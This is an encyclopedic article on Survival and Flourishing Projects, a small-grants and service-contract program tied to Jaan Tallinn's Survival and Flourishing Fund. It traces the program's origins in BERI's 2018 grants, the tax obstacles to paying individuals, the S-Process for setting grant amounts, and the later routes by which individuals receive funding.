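# Survival and Flourishing Projects (SFP), the small-grants counterpart of the Survival and Flourishing Fund

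## Where the program came from: Jaan Tallinn's donations and the handover from BERI

Survival and Flourishing Projects (SFP) offered small grants and service contracts to people and projects working on humanity's long-term prospects, through the website survivalandflourishing.org. It was for applicants without the backing of a charity, while existing charities applied to its sister organization, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). The program was first abbreviated SAF, and the edit history of the EA Forum wiki entry *Survival and Flourishing* shows the newer name replacing the old one.

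SFP and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) both grew out of grants that the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a US charity, made with Jaan Tallinn's donations. Tallinn is an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype and later became a large donor to work on existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's long-term prospects. Andrew Critch, a mathematician who has done AI research at the University of California, Berkeley, co-founded BERI and then, according to SFF, established SFF with Tallinn's support.

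BERI started in 2017 as a service organization. The Long-Term Future Fund's *March 2017* (2017) payout report lists an early grant of $14,838 to BERI for administrative, technical and expert help to researchers on existential risk. Because BERI sat outside any university, it could help several groups and move faster than a university. According to Issa Rice's *Timeline of Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*, BERI made its first two grants in September 2017, giving $100,000 each to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Future of Life Institute, two nonprofits concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. In December Tallinn gave the grants program about $5 million. In January 2018 BERI awarded $800,000 to the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches reasoning skills, to help it buy a venue. Every BERI grant that Rice records, up to the spring of 2018, went to an organization.

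### BERI's 2018 Project Grants

BERI turned to individuals that summer, with a first round of Project Grants that closed to applicants on June 30, 2018. The grants were for people whose projects were directly relevant to BERI's mission and who would need less oversight than a typical contractor. Grantees pursue their own projects, so the funder relies mostly on its judgment of the person instead of defining and checking the work, as it would with a contractor. BERI's round offered only grants, while SFP later offered service contracts as well.

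In the call, BERI listed some projects it could imagine funding: a book or research paper, a good educational video, a conference or workshop, a reading group for science and engineering students worried about existential risk, or temporary operations support for an existing organization or individual. It welcomed other ideas if applicants could explain how the project would improve humanity's long-term prospects. Applicants could live in any country if they had working English, and they could keep their jobs. BERI expected some grants to buy out part of a person's time from an existing job. In those cases, it asked for the employer's written agreement and a total workload of no more than 50 hours a week.

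A full-time project could receive up to $300,000 a year for salary and expenses combined, with no more than $150,000 of it as salary. Both limits were reduced in proportion for part-time work, so a project done one day a week could receive up to $60,000 a year, including at most $30,000 in salary. A grantee could also ask BERI to keep part of the award and spend it on the project's expenses and contractors, so that this part never became the grantee's personal income.

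Supervision was light, though BERI assigned a Grant Investigator to each project. Grantees had to finish the work or report frankly on the difficulties and lessons. If BERI saw neither a strong effort nor a valuable lesson, it could ask for the money back. One reader of the announcement objected that much of the program's value would lie in making people financially secure enough to take on ambitious projects, and that the prospect of repaying a grant after six or twelve months would undo that. BERI replied that it expected several projects to fail, thought it quite unlikely that it would demand repayment, and would arrange regular check-ins or agree in advance on what counted as "a strong effort" with anyone who was nervous. The objection still seems fair, because a person who has spent the money on rent often cannot return it, while an organization with reserves can survive doing so.

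An anonymous committee of at least three people, at least 21% of them from outside BERI, was to rank the projects and fund them from the top down within a budget of $750,000. Grantable's *Project Grants Program*, an entry on a commercial site that lists grants, reports 55 applications and 18 awards, ranging from $1,900 to $150,000 and totaling $799,465. No other source for these results, including a BERI page, has been found.

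Grantable's figures are plausible. The overspend of about $49,000 fits BERI's call, in which BERI reserved the right to adjust the budget to the quality of the applications, and the three-member anonymous committee matches BERI's plan. But Grantable also lists organizations as eligible, while BERI's call was for individuals, so the entry doesn't match the call in every detail. If the numbers hold, one applicant in three succeeded and the average award was about $44,000. Grantable puts the review at roughly 77 person-hours, or about an hour and a half per application. A BERI grant committee and the board then had to approve the awards, and each winner needed a grant agreement, including the recipient of $1,900.

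### The handover of 2019

A year later BERI decided to stop handling most of Tallinn's giving. Griffes reposted BERI's notice on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good, on August 27, 2019, as *BERI handing off Jaan Tallinn's grantmaking* (Griffes, 2019). BERI planned to hand over its role in grants funded by Tallinn's donations to one or more separate teams or processes. Critch would oversee the transfer and probably keep advising Tallinn independently. BERI understood that Tallinn would continue to use other grantmakers to sponsor grants to reduce existential risk.

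The notice covered grants to organizations with 501(c)(3) status (charities under US tax law), but not grants to individuals, which Tallinn had also funded. BERI would keep making individual grants tied to its own collaborations, but it had not decided whether to ask Tallinn to fund another open competition like the one in 2018. Unlike that competition, the organizational grants had, or would soon have, a new program to move to.

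SFF began in 2019 with a grant of about $2 million from BERI's Organizational Grants Program, as the Survival and Flourishing Fund recounts, and that money had come from Tallinn. SFF's first public call for applications came on September 9, within two weeks of the notice. In *Survival and Flourishing Fund grant applications open until October 4th*, Habryka (2019) announced between $1 million and $2 million for organizations working on humanity's long-term survival and flourishing. Oliver Habryka, who was helping evaluate applications, described SFF as taking over "a significant chunk" of BERI's grantmaking. The details of the round were at survivalandflourishing.org, the address that later belonged to SFP.

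Only charities could apply. Anyone else with a project had to join an established charity, found one, or persuade one to sponsor them. A reader asked whether academics were eligible, since a university is legally a charity. Habryka thought such a grant was possible, and a later reply reported that Critch had said it seemed fine.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2019-Q4 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2019) lists 29 grants totaling about $2 million, each with a receiving charity. (The S-Process is SFF's method for turning evaluators' estimates into grant amounts.) One grant supported an individual, Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of progress. Tallinn's $20,000 for Crawford went to the Mercatus Center, a research center at George Mason University, which shows that an individual could receive support if an institution agreed to accept the money.

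In the second call, *Survival and Flourishing grant applications open until March 7th*, published on January 28, 2020, habryka (2020) wrote that SFF had taken over most of BERI's grantmaking and planned to give out between $0.8 million and $1.5 million. The web address was now survivalandflourishing.fund. The round was still restricted to charities, but the organizers had "some initial plans" for another aimed more at projects and individuals, with "nothing concrete yet". This is the earliest sign of what became SFP, though habryka did not name the program or mention BERI's 2018 competition as its model. That link is an inference from the common donor, Critch's place in both organizations, and the gap left by the August notice.

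### Why a person is harder to pay than a charity

A charity with 501(c)(3) status has already satisfied the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) that it exists for charitable purposes, and donors can rely on that status. Someone who pays a private person has to establish in some other way that the payment serves a charitable purpose.

SFF probably faced a sharper difficulty because of where it kept its money. It maintains a donor-advised fund (DAF) at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. The IRS defines a DAF as a separate account at a charity, the "sponsoring organization", made up of contributions from individual donors. Once a donor has paid in, the money legally belongs to the sponsoring organization, and the donor can only advise on how to invest it and where to send it.

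Congress restricted those destinations in 2006. Under the United States Code's *Donor Advised Funds* (2023) subchapter, the tax treatment of a payment depends on who receives it:

- A payment to an ordinary public charity carries no tax.
- A payment to another kind of body, such as a company, escapes the tax only if it has a charitable purpose and the sponsoring organization exercises "expenditure responsibility", a legal duty to see that the recipient spends the money as intended and reports on it.
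- A payment to a natural person is taxable whatever its purpose. The sponsoring organization owes 20% of the amount, and a manager who knowingly approved the payment owes another 5%, up to $10,000.

On a $50,000 grant to an independent researcher, the penalty tax would be $10,000 for the sponsoring organization and $2,500 for the manager, so a community foundation has good reason to refuse the payment.

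The background to the rule is abuse by donors. The Internal Revenue Service's *Donor-Advised Funds Guide Sheet Explanation* (2008) describes how the New Dynamics Foundation had let donors use their accounts to save for retirement, fund scholarships for relatives, and pay their own children to do charitable work. A flat tax on payments to people prevents the simplest form of this abuse, but it also applies to honest payments to strangers.

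Funds that support individuals' travel, study or similar purposes qualify for an exception only if the sponsoring organization appoints every member of the selection committee, the donor and the donor's associates do not control that committee, and the board approves an objective selection procedure in advance. These conditions would have been awkward for SFF, whose process exists to help donors decide where their money goes.

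These restrictions did not hinder BERI in 2018, because the tax applies to distributions from donor-advised funds, not to payments a public charity makes to people from its own general funds. If BERI held Tallinn's donations in its general funds, which seems likely, then moving the money to SFF's account also removed a simple way of paying individuals.

Habryka stated the rule in both calls but gave no reason for it. The familiar explanation is that sending money to individuals is much more complicated logistically and legally, but this comes from a commenter under the September post, who offered it as a personal understanding. SFF's organizers came closest to giving a reason in the form for their second round of 2020, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF org funding application for 2020-h2* (2020). They warned that applicants without a recognized charity to receive the money were likely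 to be rejected because "the grant will be difficult to make".

The calls and the form do not mention the tax on DAF payments, so its role is an inference, and an incomplete one. SFF's description of its account does not say when the account was opened. Tallinn also took part in the 2019 round as a separate funder, and his grants went through charities too, although the announcement does not show that they came from a DAF. The tax would explain SFF's own grants well. Tallinn's may have gone through charities because individuals are generally harder to vet and pay, or because it was easier to run one round under one rule.

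Projects without charitable status usually get around this obstacle by using a fiscal sponsor, a charity that receives and administers money for them. Social and Environmental Entrepreneurs, a 501(c)(3) organization in Calabasas, California, does this for about 120 projects. According to its donation page, *Social & Environmental Entrepreneurs*, it processes their donations, pays their bills, files their government paperwork and issues tax receipts. Two recipients in SFF's first round, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute and the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, received their grants through it. The arrangement suits an ongoing project with a budget and staff, but one person who wants three months to write a paper could spend much of that time finding a sponsor and reaching an agreement with it.

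SFP instead had its own sponsor, so applicants would not have needed to find a charity. The funding notice *Apply for Funding to do Speculative AI Safety Work* records that the program, then still called SAF, was a sponsored project of Social and Environmental Entrepreneurs. The program was in place by late summer 2020, because SFF's form for that round, due on September 5, suggested that individuals with no charity to receive a grant apply to SAF at survivalandflourishing.org. Habryka had reported nothing concrete at the end of January, so the program most likely took shape over the next seven months.

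## What SFP offered, to whom, and what it funded

SFP made grants toward people's own projects and offered service contracts for defined work. The public record is fairly clear about who could apply, but it gives no priority areas, application form, evaluators, grant sizes or names of individual recipients for the program.

### Who could apply

The fullest description in the program's own words appears in *List of EA funding opportunities*, a guide to funders in the effective altruism movement. The compiler copied text from each funder's website, and its deadlines date the guide to about October 2021, when the program still used the name SAF.

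SAF's stated mission was to secure "funding and fiscal sponsorship" for projects that would help humans and other sentient beings survive and flourish over the long term. It generally made grants to individuals rather than public charities, while SFF did the reverse.

SFF later described the offer a little differently. A line at the top of the page for its *SFF-2020-H2 Grant Round Application Announcement* (2020) directs visitors to SFP for "smaller grants and service contracts" for projects that "don't yet have an institutional home". On that wording, a group with no legal entity could qualify as easily as a lone researcher. The word "yet" suggests that SFF expected some of these projects to join or found a charity eventually, at which point they could apply to SFF.

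Fiscal sponsorship may have mattered to some applicants as much as money, because a group without charitable status can't normally offer its donors a tax deduction. SAF's description could mean either that it planned to bring other projects under its own arrangement with Social and Environmental Entrepreneurs or that it planned to help them find their own sponsors. There is no known example of a project that SAF sponsored.

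"Smaller" is also imprecise. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2020-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2020) has 29 entries, from $13,000 to $779,000, and just over half are for $56,000 or less. BERI's 2018 awards to individuals reportedly averaged about $44,000, so a typical grant to an individual could be close in size to a typical SFF entry. None of these descriptions gives a minimum or maximum for SFP grants.

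### Grants and service contracts

An invented example shows the difference between a grant and a service contract. A researcher is to receive $15,000 to write a report on sharing vaccines during a severe pandemic. If the money is a grant, the report was probably the researcher's idea. Two months in, the researcher may decide that manufacturing is the real bottleneck, explain this to the funder, and change the plan. The researcher must make an honest effort, spend the money in line with the grant's purpose, and usually give some account of the results. If the report is poor, the funder's main recourse is to reject the researcher's next application, unless the agreement allows it to reclaim money, as BERI's did in 2018.

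If the $15,000 is a fee under a service contract, the funder might ask for 40 pages comparing six countries, with a draft by March. The researcher owes that document and needs the funder's consent to write about manufacturing instead. The funder can send back a draft that falls short and, depending on the terms, withhold payment. But it also has to write the specification, read the drafts and decide whether the work is good enough. For a small program, that staff time could cost more than the occasional failed grant.

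The distinction is less clear in practice, since a funder can propose a project and still fund it with a grant. SFF's *Initiative Committee* does this. On the committee's page, SFF distinguishes gifts toward a group's general operations from grants for "specific project ideas that we propose". The recipient's obligations are therefore a better test than who thought of the project.

*Grant Funding Award* is an undated template letter from Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC), the company that runs SFF's software and operations, for passing on Tallinn's money. The recipient must accept a stated purpose, sign terms and conditions, and return a bank form and an IRS W-9, which gives the payer the recipient's US taxpayer identification number. SFP's terms may have been different.

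SFF's phrase "service contracts for mission-aligned projects" could mean that SFP hired people to carry out projects, or that it paid contractors, such as a web designer or an accountant, to help projects that other people ran. BERI had offered something like the second in 2018, when grantees could leave part of an award with BERI to spend on their contractors. Either reading is reasonable without an SFP contract to examine.

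### Subjects and the donor's priorities

There is no known list of SFP's priority areas. Its mission covered any project that would help sentient life survive and flourish over the long term. This was broader than SFF's stated goal for its late 2020 round, which referred to "humanity's long-term prospects". SFP's mission could include work on animals or other minds, although no known award funded any.

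*Apply for Funding to do Speculative AI Safety Work* lists SAF and SFF together under AI safety and policy and information security, which could make SAF's program seem narrower than it was. Most of the entry describes SFF's Speculation Grants, quick grants from about 20 volunteers who share a budget of roughly $10 million, so neither the subject labels nor the budget can safely be attributed to SAF.

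Tallinn's priorities are better documented, but they are a donor's views, not SFP's criteria. In *Jaan Tallinn's Philanthropic Pledge*, he announced a page explaining his philanthropic policies and a commitment for 2020 to 2024. SFF linked to his priorities in its call for late 2020. The Future of Life Institute's interview *Jaan Tallinn on Avoiding Civilizational Pitfalls and Surviving the 21st Century*, published on April 21, 2021, covered topics including existential risk from AI, synthetic biology and "unknown unknowns", meaning dangers that nobody has yet identified.

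Tallinn's giving had a similar emphasis. The Survival and Flourishing Fund reported that the S-Process recommendations for his money in late 2020 totaled about $2.7 million. Nearly half was for two groups that research AI safety, the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Smaller amounts were for a conference on AI and ethics and for Jason Crawford's writing on the history of progress. If Tallinn's money also paid for SFP's grants, an applicant working on AI had some reason for optimism, but that is a guess, since almost nothing is known about SFP's decisions.

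### Applying, being chosen and getting paid

The first known invitation to apply to SAF appeared in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's September 2020 form, which referred individuals to SAF. The Fund's own form would have suited individuals badly because it asked for an organization chart, an anonymized list of staff pay, a long written attachment, and a plan for spending the money over at least a year. Someone who wanted three months' support to write a paper would have had no staff to list and wouldn't have needed a year-long budget. SAF may have used a shorter form, but no copy is known.

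By about October 2021, SAF was inviting visitors to join a newsletter and hear about "future funded project rounds", which suggests that it took applications in rounds rather than all year. It probably had no round open at the time, even though *List of EA funding opportunities* listed it among the opportunities then open. The word "future" doesn't show whether there had been an earlier round.

In the meantime, individuals could apply to EA Funds, a group of grantmaking funds in the effective altruism movement. It accepted applications at any time from both individuals and organizations, and its grants were typically between $5,000 and $100,000. Its Long-Term Future Fund supported much the same kind of work as SAF. According to EA Funds' update *September 2020* (2020), the fund planned to keep concentrating on individuals and small projects because private donors could not easily make such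 grants and large grantmakers were less active in this area.

Tallinn also supported this alternative. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants table lists two 2021 recommendations that his money go to the Long-Term Future Fund, one for $675,000 and one for $1,417,000. The total, about $2.1 million, is more than twice what BERI reportedly awarded in its 2018 competition for individuals. SFP may have been less necessary because an established fund could already vet and pay individuals, though nobody involved is known to have given that as a reason for anything SFP did.

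SFP's evaluators are also unknown. SAF described its leadership as overlapping with SFF's, which makes Andrew Critch a likely participant. In September 2020 SFF was still sending applicants to survivalandflourishing.org to read about SFF's Advisors. That could mean the same people advised both programs, or the link may have been outdated, since SFF had used that address for its first public call in 2019. There is no evidence on whether SAF used the S-Process to choose among individuals.

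A sponsored project usually has no separate legal existence, so SFP's sponsor, Social and Environmental Entrepreneurs, probably signed the agreements and sent the money. Because it was a public charity paying from its own funds, it would have avoided the tax on payments from donor-advised funds to individuals.

### Known awards

The only award publicly tied to the program by name is a $218,000 grant to the University of Oxford, for which SFF lists SAF as the source. No known grant list, CV or paper acknowledgment credits SFP or SAF with supporting a named individual or a small project.

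SFF has also supported individuals by sending money through institutions, so some entries in its table look like SFP grants. In the first half of 2020, Tallinn gave $30,000 through Johns Hopkins University for Milan Griffes to pursue a graduate degree in mental health. In 2026 he gave $26,000 through the charity Epistea for research led by Petr Salaba. Both entries come from SFF rounds and name the institution that accepted the money, so they are not evidence of SFP's work.

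The lack of named recipients is only weak evidence that SFP funded nobody, because it could have made a dozen small grants and left very little trace of them. SFF promised to list all of its own grants on its homepage, but SFP is not known to have made a similar promise. A US charity's public tax return gives totals for grants to individuals without naming them, and a sponsor with about 120 projects would not report SFP's share separately. Some recipients also prefer privacy, and EA Funds accepts applications from people who want to remain anonymous in its public reports.

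### Names and dates

The organizations' early names matched their web addresses. SFF was "Survival and Flourishing .Fund" and SAF was "Survival and Flourishing .Org". SFF still called SFC "Survival and Flourishing .Com" in its announcement for late 2023, but now calls it Survival and Flourishing Corp.

The name "Survival and Flourishing Projects" seems to have appeared later. Editors of the EA Forum wiki were using "SAF" in August 2021 and apparently switched to the new name around the end of March 2022, though the program itself could have changed its name earlier. They first abbreviated the new name as "SAP" and corrected this to "SFP" in June, but they missed two sentences, so the entry still mentions "SAP", which was never a separate program.

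The line at the top of SFF's announcement for late 2020 uses the name SFP, which seems to contradict this order, but SFF most likely added that line to all its announcements later. SFF used SAF in the application form for the same round, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2023-H2 Grant Round Application Announcement* (2023) has the same line as the late 2020 announcement.

The 2023 page is therefore the better evidence of how long the program lasted. SFF could not have published it before 2023, so it was still referring people to SFP that year or later. In the same announcement, SFF opened its rounds to for-profit companies for the first time but still referred projects without an institution elsewhere. By 2026, the introduction on SFF's home page no longer mentioned SFP.

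There is good evidence that SFP started in 2020, but not that it ended in 2021. The only known award came from a round due to pay out in December 2020. Yet SAF was advertising future rounds in about October 2021, and no notice of its closure is known. SFP may have stopped making grants long before SFF stopped referring people to it, since outdated links can stay on a website for years.

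## How SFP and the Survival and Flourishing Fund divided the work

SFF referred projects without an institution to SFP, but neither organization was part of the other. Editors of the EA Forum wiki wrote that the two shared a mission and leadership and worked closely together but were "not formally related". According to what seems to be SFF's own description, reprinted in *Apply for Funding to do Speculative AI Safety Work*, there was "no formal relationship" and the leadership was "overlapping", so some of SFP's leaders may have had no role at SFF.

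The two programs also kept their money at different charities, so someone who helped lead both could not simply move money between them.

The division was less clear in daily work. *The Survival and Flourishing Fund grant applications open* (2021), a notice about SFF's second round of that year, directs questions to an SFF mailing list or to a person with an address at survivalandflourishing.org, which was SFP's site. That person may have worked for both programs, or SFF may have kept an old address from 2019, when it used the site.

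No known document links SFP to SFC, the company behind SFF's software. In its call for late 2023, the Survival and Flourishing Fund named SFC as a partner in the round and SFP as a source of smaller grants, but did not connect the two. Their similar names and common tie to SFF are the only signs of a link. SFC is much closer to SFF than to SFP. In *Podcast Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects*, Oliver Habryka described SFF as run by a board of three: Andrew Critch, SFC's chief executive Ethan Ashkie, and Eric Rogstad, a software engineer.

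### How the S-Process sets grant amounts

SFF makes most of its recommendations through the S-Process, short for "Simulation Process". The Recommenders, who evaluate the applications, do not vote on a common list. Each one in effect directs a share of the money, and software works out where the shares go:

1. Recommenders give each application a marginal value function, a curve that shows how much good the next dollar would do once the applicant has received a given amount. The curve normally falls, since the first $50,000 might pay for a researcher and the tenth for nicer offices.
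2. They discuss the applications and revise their curves.
3. Each funder draws similar curves for the Recommenders, to state how much it values deferring to each of them and how fast that value falls as more money follows one person's judgment.
4. The software hands out the money in small steps. Each step goes to the Recommender the funder values most at that point, and then to the application that Recommender values most.
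5. The funders look at the results and can change the final amounts.

In a made-up example, applicants X, Y and Z each ask for $100,000, and a funder lets Recommenders A and B direct $100,000 each. For simplicity, the scores below stay constant until an applicant has the full amount.

| Value per dollar | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommender A | 9 | 0 | 5 |
| Recommender B | 0 | 9 | 5 |
| Average | 4.5 | 4.5 | 5 |

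A gives everything to X and B gives everything to Y. Z gets nothing, although it has the highest average and both Recommenders think fairly well of it. A committee that ranked applicants by average would have funded Z first.

The grants also depend on how much the funder trusts A and B. If the funder let A direct $150,000 and B only $50,000, A would fund X's request in full and give the remaining $50,000 to Z, while Y would get half of what it asked for.

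The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) deliberately uses a system that, according to its late 2020 announcement, generally favors projects that at least one Recommender is excited to fund. This helps unusual projects, which often divide evaluators and would do badly if their ratings were averaged. But it also means one person's mistake can be enough to fund a bad project, even when everyone else sees the mistake. As a partial check, any Recommender in that round could veto the group's public endorsement of a grant, though a funder could still pay for it.

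The result is less extreme when each additional dollar to an organization is worth less than the one before. Suppose each nonzero score in the table applies only to the first dollar and then declines in a straight line to zero at $100,000. A funds X first, but once X has about $44,000, its next dollar is worth less to A than Z's first, so A begins to fund Z as well. B does the same with Y and Z. X and Y end up with about $74,000 each, and Z with about $53,000.

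That arithmetic is awkward for the applicants SFP was meant to serve. An organization that receives 74% of its request can usually cope by hiring one fewer person. But a researcher who needs exactly $20,000 to finish a paper, and whom a Recommender scores in the same way, would get about $15,000 and might not finish. Recommenders who notice the problem can avoid it by drawing a curve that stays high up to the last dollar.

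SFF later gave averages some weight. For the round covered in its *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024), it added a "synthetic mean Recommender", a simulated participant whose curves were the average of everyone else's. This Recommender accounted for $1.69 million of the $19.01 million recommended. That included $194,000 for three applicants in roughly the position of Z (The Future Society, Pour Demain and History Lab), whose entire recommendations came from it.

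No source shows SFP using the S-Process for its own applicants, though its one known award came out of one of SFF's S-Process rounds.

### The $218,000 grant to Oxford

Three funders took part in SFF's round for the second half of 2020: Tallinn, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, and SFF itself. In the announcement, SFF listed itself as the source of eight grants totaling $650,000. The largest was $218,000 to the University of Oxford for the Research Scholars Programme, which supported early-career researchers at the university's Future of Humanity Institute.

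In its later table of all its grants, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) lists the source of the Oxford grant as "SAF", SFP's earlier name, and the source of the other seven grants as "SFF DAF", meaning its donor-advised fund.

The change is probably a deliberate correction. Whoever prepared the table replaced "SFF" with something more specific in all eight rows and changed the receiving charity for the Center for Applied Utilitarianism grant to "N/A", which suggests they were recording how the payments were finally arranged. If so, SFF's Recommenders supported the Oxford grant and the money then came through SAF.

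SFF gave no reason for using SAF. It had warned in the announcement that some grants might be too difficult or slow to complete, and an American donor-advised fund can face extra checks when paying a British university. But the same table lists the University of Cambridge itself as the recipient of a $40,000 grant from SFF's fund in 2019, so the fund did not exclude foreign universities.

The table lists only SAF, not who gave SAF the money. The obvious guess is Tallinn, who separately gave the Oxford program $30,000 in the same round. The table also doesn't show how much money SAF had or whether it spent the rest on individuals.

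The grant shows that the two programs did not always keep to their usual roles. SAF generally left public charities to SFF, yet its only known award went to a large university. The award was also large, ranking fifth among the round's 29 entries. SFF seems to have counted it as part of its own giving, since the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* gives a total of $3.625 million for the round, and the other 28 entries add up to about $3.39 million.

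### How individuals received money through SFF and SFC

SFF's tables include a number of people whose work Tallinn supported without any mention of SFP. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists these among others:

| Person | Round | Amount | Who received the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milan Griffes | First half of 2020 | $30,000 | Johns Hopkins University |
| Andrew Critch | First half of 2021 | $898,000 | UC Berkeley Foundation |
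| Elizabeth Van Nostrand | Second half of 2022 | $25,000 | Center for Applied Rationality |
| Haydn Belfield | Initiative Committee, 2024 | $16,000 | Haydn Belfield |
| Zvi Mowshowitz | Initiative Committee, 2024 | $200,000 | Zvi Mowshowitz |
| John Wentworth | 2025 | $258,000 | Lightcone Infrastructure |
| James Payor | 2025 | $202,000 | Good Forever Foundation |
| Petr Salaba | 2026 | $26,000 | Epistea |

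Most of these grants went through a host charity. This route existed before SFP and has continued since SFF stopped mentioning SFP. It works for both large and small grants, but it is much easier for a researcher already at Johns Hopkins or Berkeley than for someone working alone.

The two payments directly to people came from SFF's Initiative Committee, which began making grants in 2024. According to SFF, the committee hosts discussions among Tallinn, Critch, Rogstad and two to five anonymous voters, who approve or reject each grant. Belfield's $16,000 topped up a scholarship for work on the international governance of technologies with catastrophic potential. Mowshowitz, a writer, received an "unconditional gift".

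SFF processes the committee's grants through SFC. This probably made direct payments to individuals possible, because the tax on such payments applies to donor-advised funds and SFC is a company, though SFF has not given this as its reason. The committee has also funded individuals through host organizations. Two entries of $100,000 for Jacob Lagerros, to build prototypes of hardware that could limit how AI chips are used, went to the Center for Applied Rationality.

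However, nobody can apply to the committee. Its members look for people and groups themselves, and SFF offers outsiders only an email address that it describes as "by-default unresponsive", so people the members don't know have little chance. Mowshowitz, for example, was a Recommender in SFF's main round that same year. Direct payments to people also make up only two of the committee's 28 listed entries for 2024, and $216,000 of about $16.6 million.

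### Speculation Grants and grants to companies

Speculation Grants can be as quick as those of a small-grants program. One person, called a Speculator, can approve a grant within a week, without waiting for a round to finish. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF’s Speculation Grants Program*, last updated in February 2025, about 40 Speculators had a combined budget of roughly $20 million. Tallinn provided all of the money.

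A Speculation Grant is an advance on whatever the applicant might receive in the next S-Process round. If a Speculator approves $50,000 and the round later recommends $120,000, SFF pays the remaining $70,000. If the round recommends only $20,000, the applicant keeps the $50,000. A similar case occurred in 2024, when the round recommended $32,000 for a laboratory at the Australian National University that works on machine intelligence and moral theory and had a Speculation Grant of $480,000.

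SFF holds Speculators accountable for such differences by adjusting their budgets. In SFF's example, a Speculator named Alice has a budget of $200,000 and recommends a $50,000 grant, leaving $150,000. The next round's Recommenders judge that the grant did as much good as $33,000 spent as effectively as the round's best dollar. If Tallinn has set aside enough to return $3 for each $1 of that value, Alice's budget grows by $99,000, to $249,000. If the Recommenders had considered the grant worthless, it would have added nothing to her budget. Alice never owns any of this money, and the budget only records how far SFF plans to follow her advice.

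Speculation Grants reach applicants quickly, but applicants still have to complete SFF's full application, and they need a Speculation Grant to be guaranteed a place in the round. The grants' role in securing that place may explain why they are small. More than half of the Speculation Grants that SFF listed for 2024 were for exactly $10,000 or $20,000, often to organizations for which the round then recommended several times as much. SFF pays most Speculation Grants from its donor-advised fund, so the legal obstacle to paying individuals remains.

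SFF first accepted applications from companies in the second half of 2023. It offered them "non-dilutive" grants, meaning the funder takes no share of the company, and required them to use the money for a philanthropic purpose. SFF expected most or all of these grants to come from SFC. Since then, a person without a charity has in principle been able to set up a company and apply through it, though this would mean a lot of paperwork for a $15,000 project.

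SFF's rules for 2026 keep the same boundary. A nonprofit project must either have charity status or have a host or fiscal sponsor with that status. A company must already be incorporated and have a company bank account. Individuals without a fiscal sponsor are not eligible.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) requires an institution to receive its grants. A lack of money does not explain this restriction. SFF expects to distribute $63.64 million in connection with its 2026 Main Round, more than twice the top of its $14 million to $28 million estimate and over 17 times the total for late 2020. Small amounts are also eligible. One 2026 entry, for a project called Viva City Galactic, is for $4,000 and went through a sponsoring charity.

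### Who does SFP's former job?

None of these routes does everything SFP did. The Initiative Committee can pay people who have no institution, but they can't apply to it. They can apply for a Speculation Grant or to an S-Process round only after they have found a sponsor or formed a company. SFF does not present any of its current routes as a way to get a service contract, and no source calls any of them SFP's successor.

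Host charities and fiscal sponsors probably come closest to filling SFP's role, because they let people with small projects get SFF money. In the 2026 Main Round, six entries went through Ashgro, a fiscal sponsor used by many AI safety projects. Another five, for projects outside BERI, went through BERI, which had made its own grants to individuals in 2018, before SFP began.
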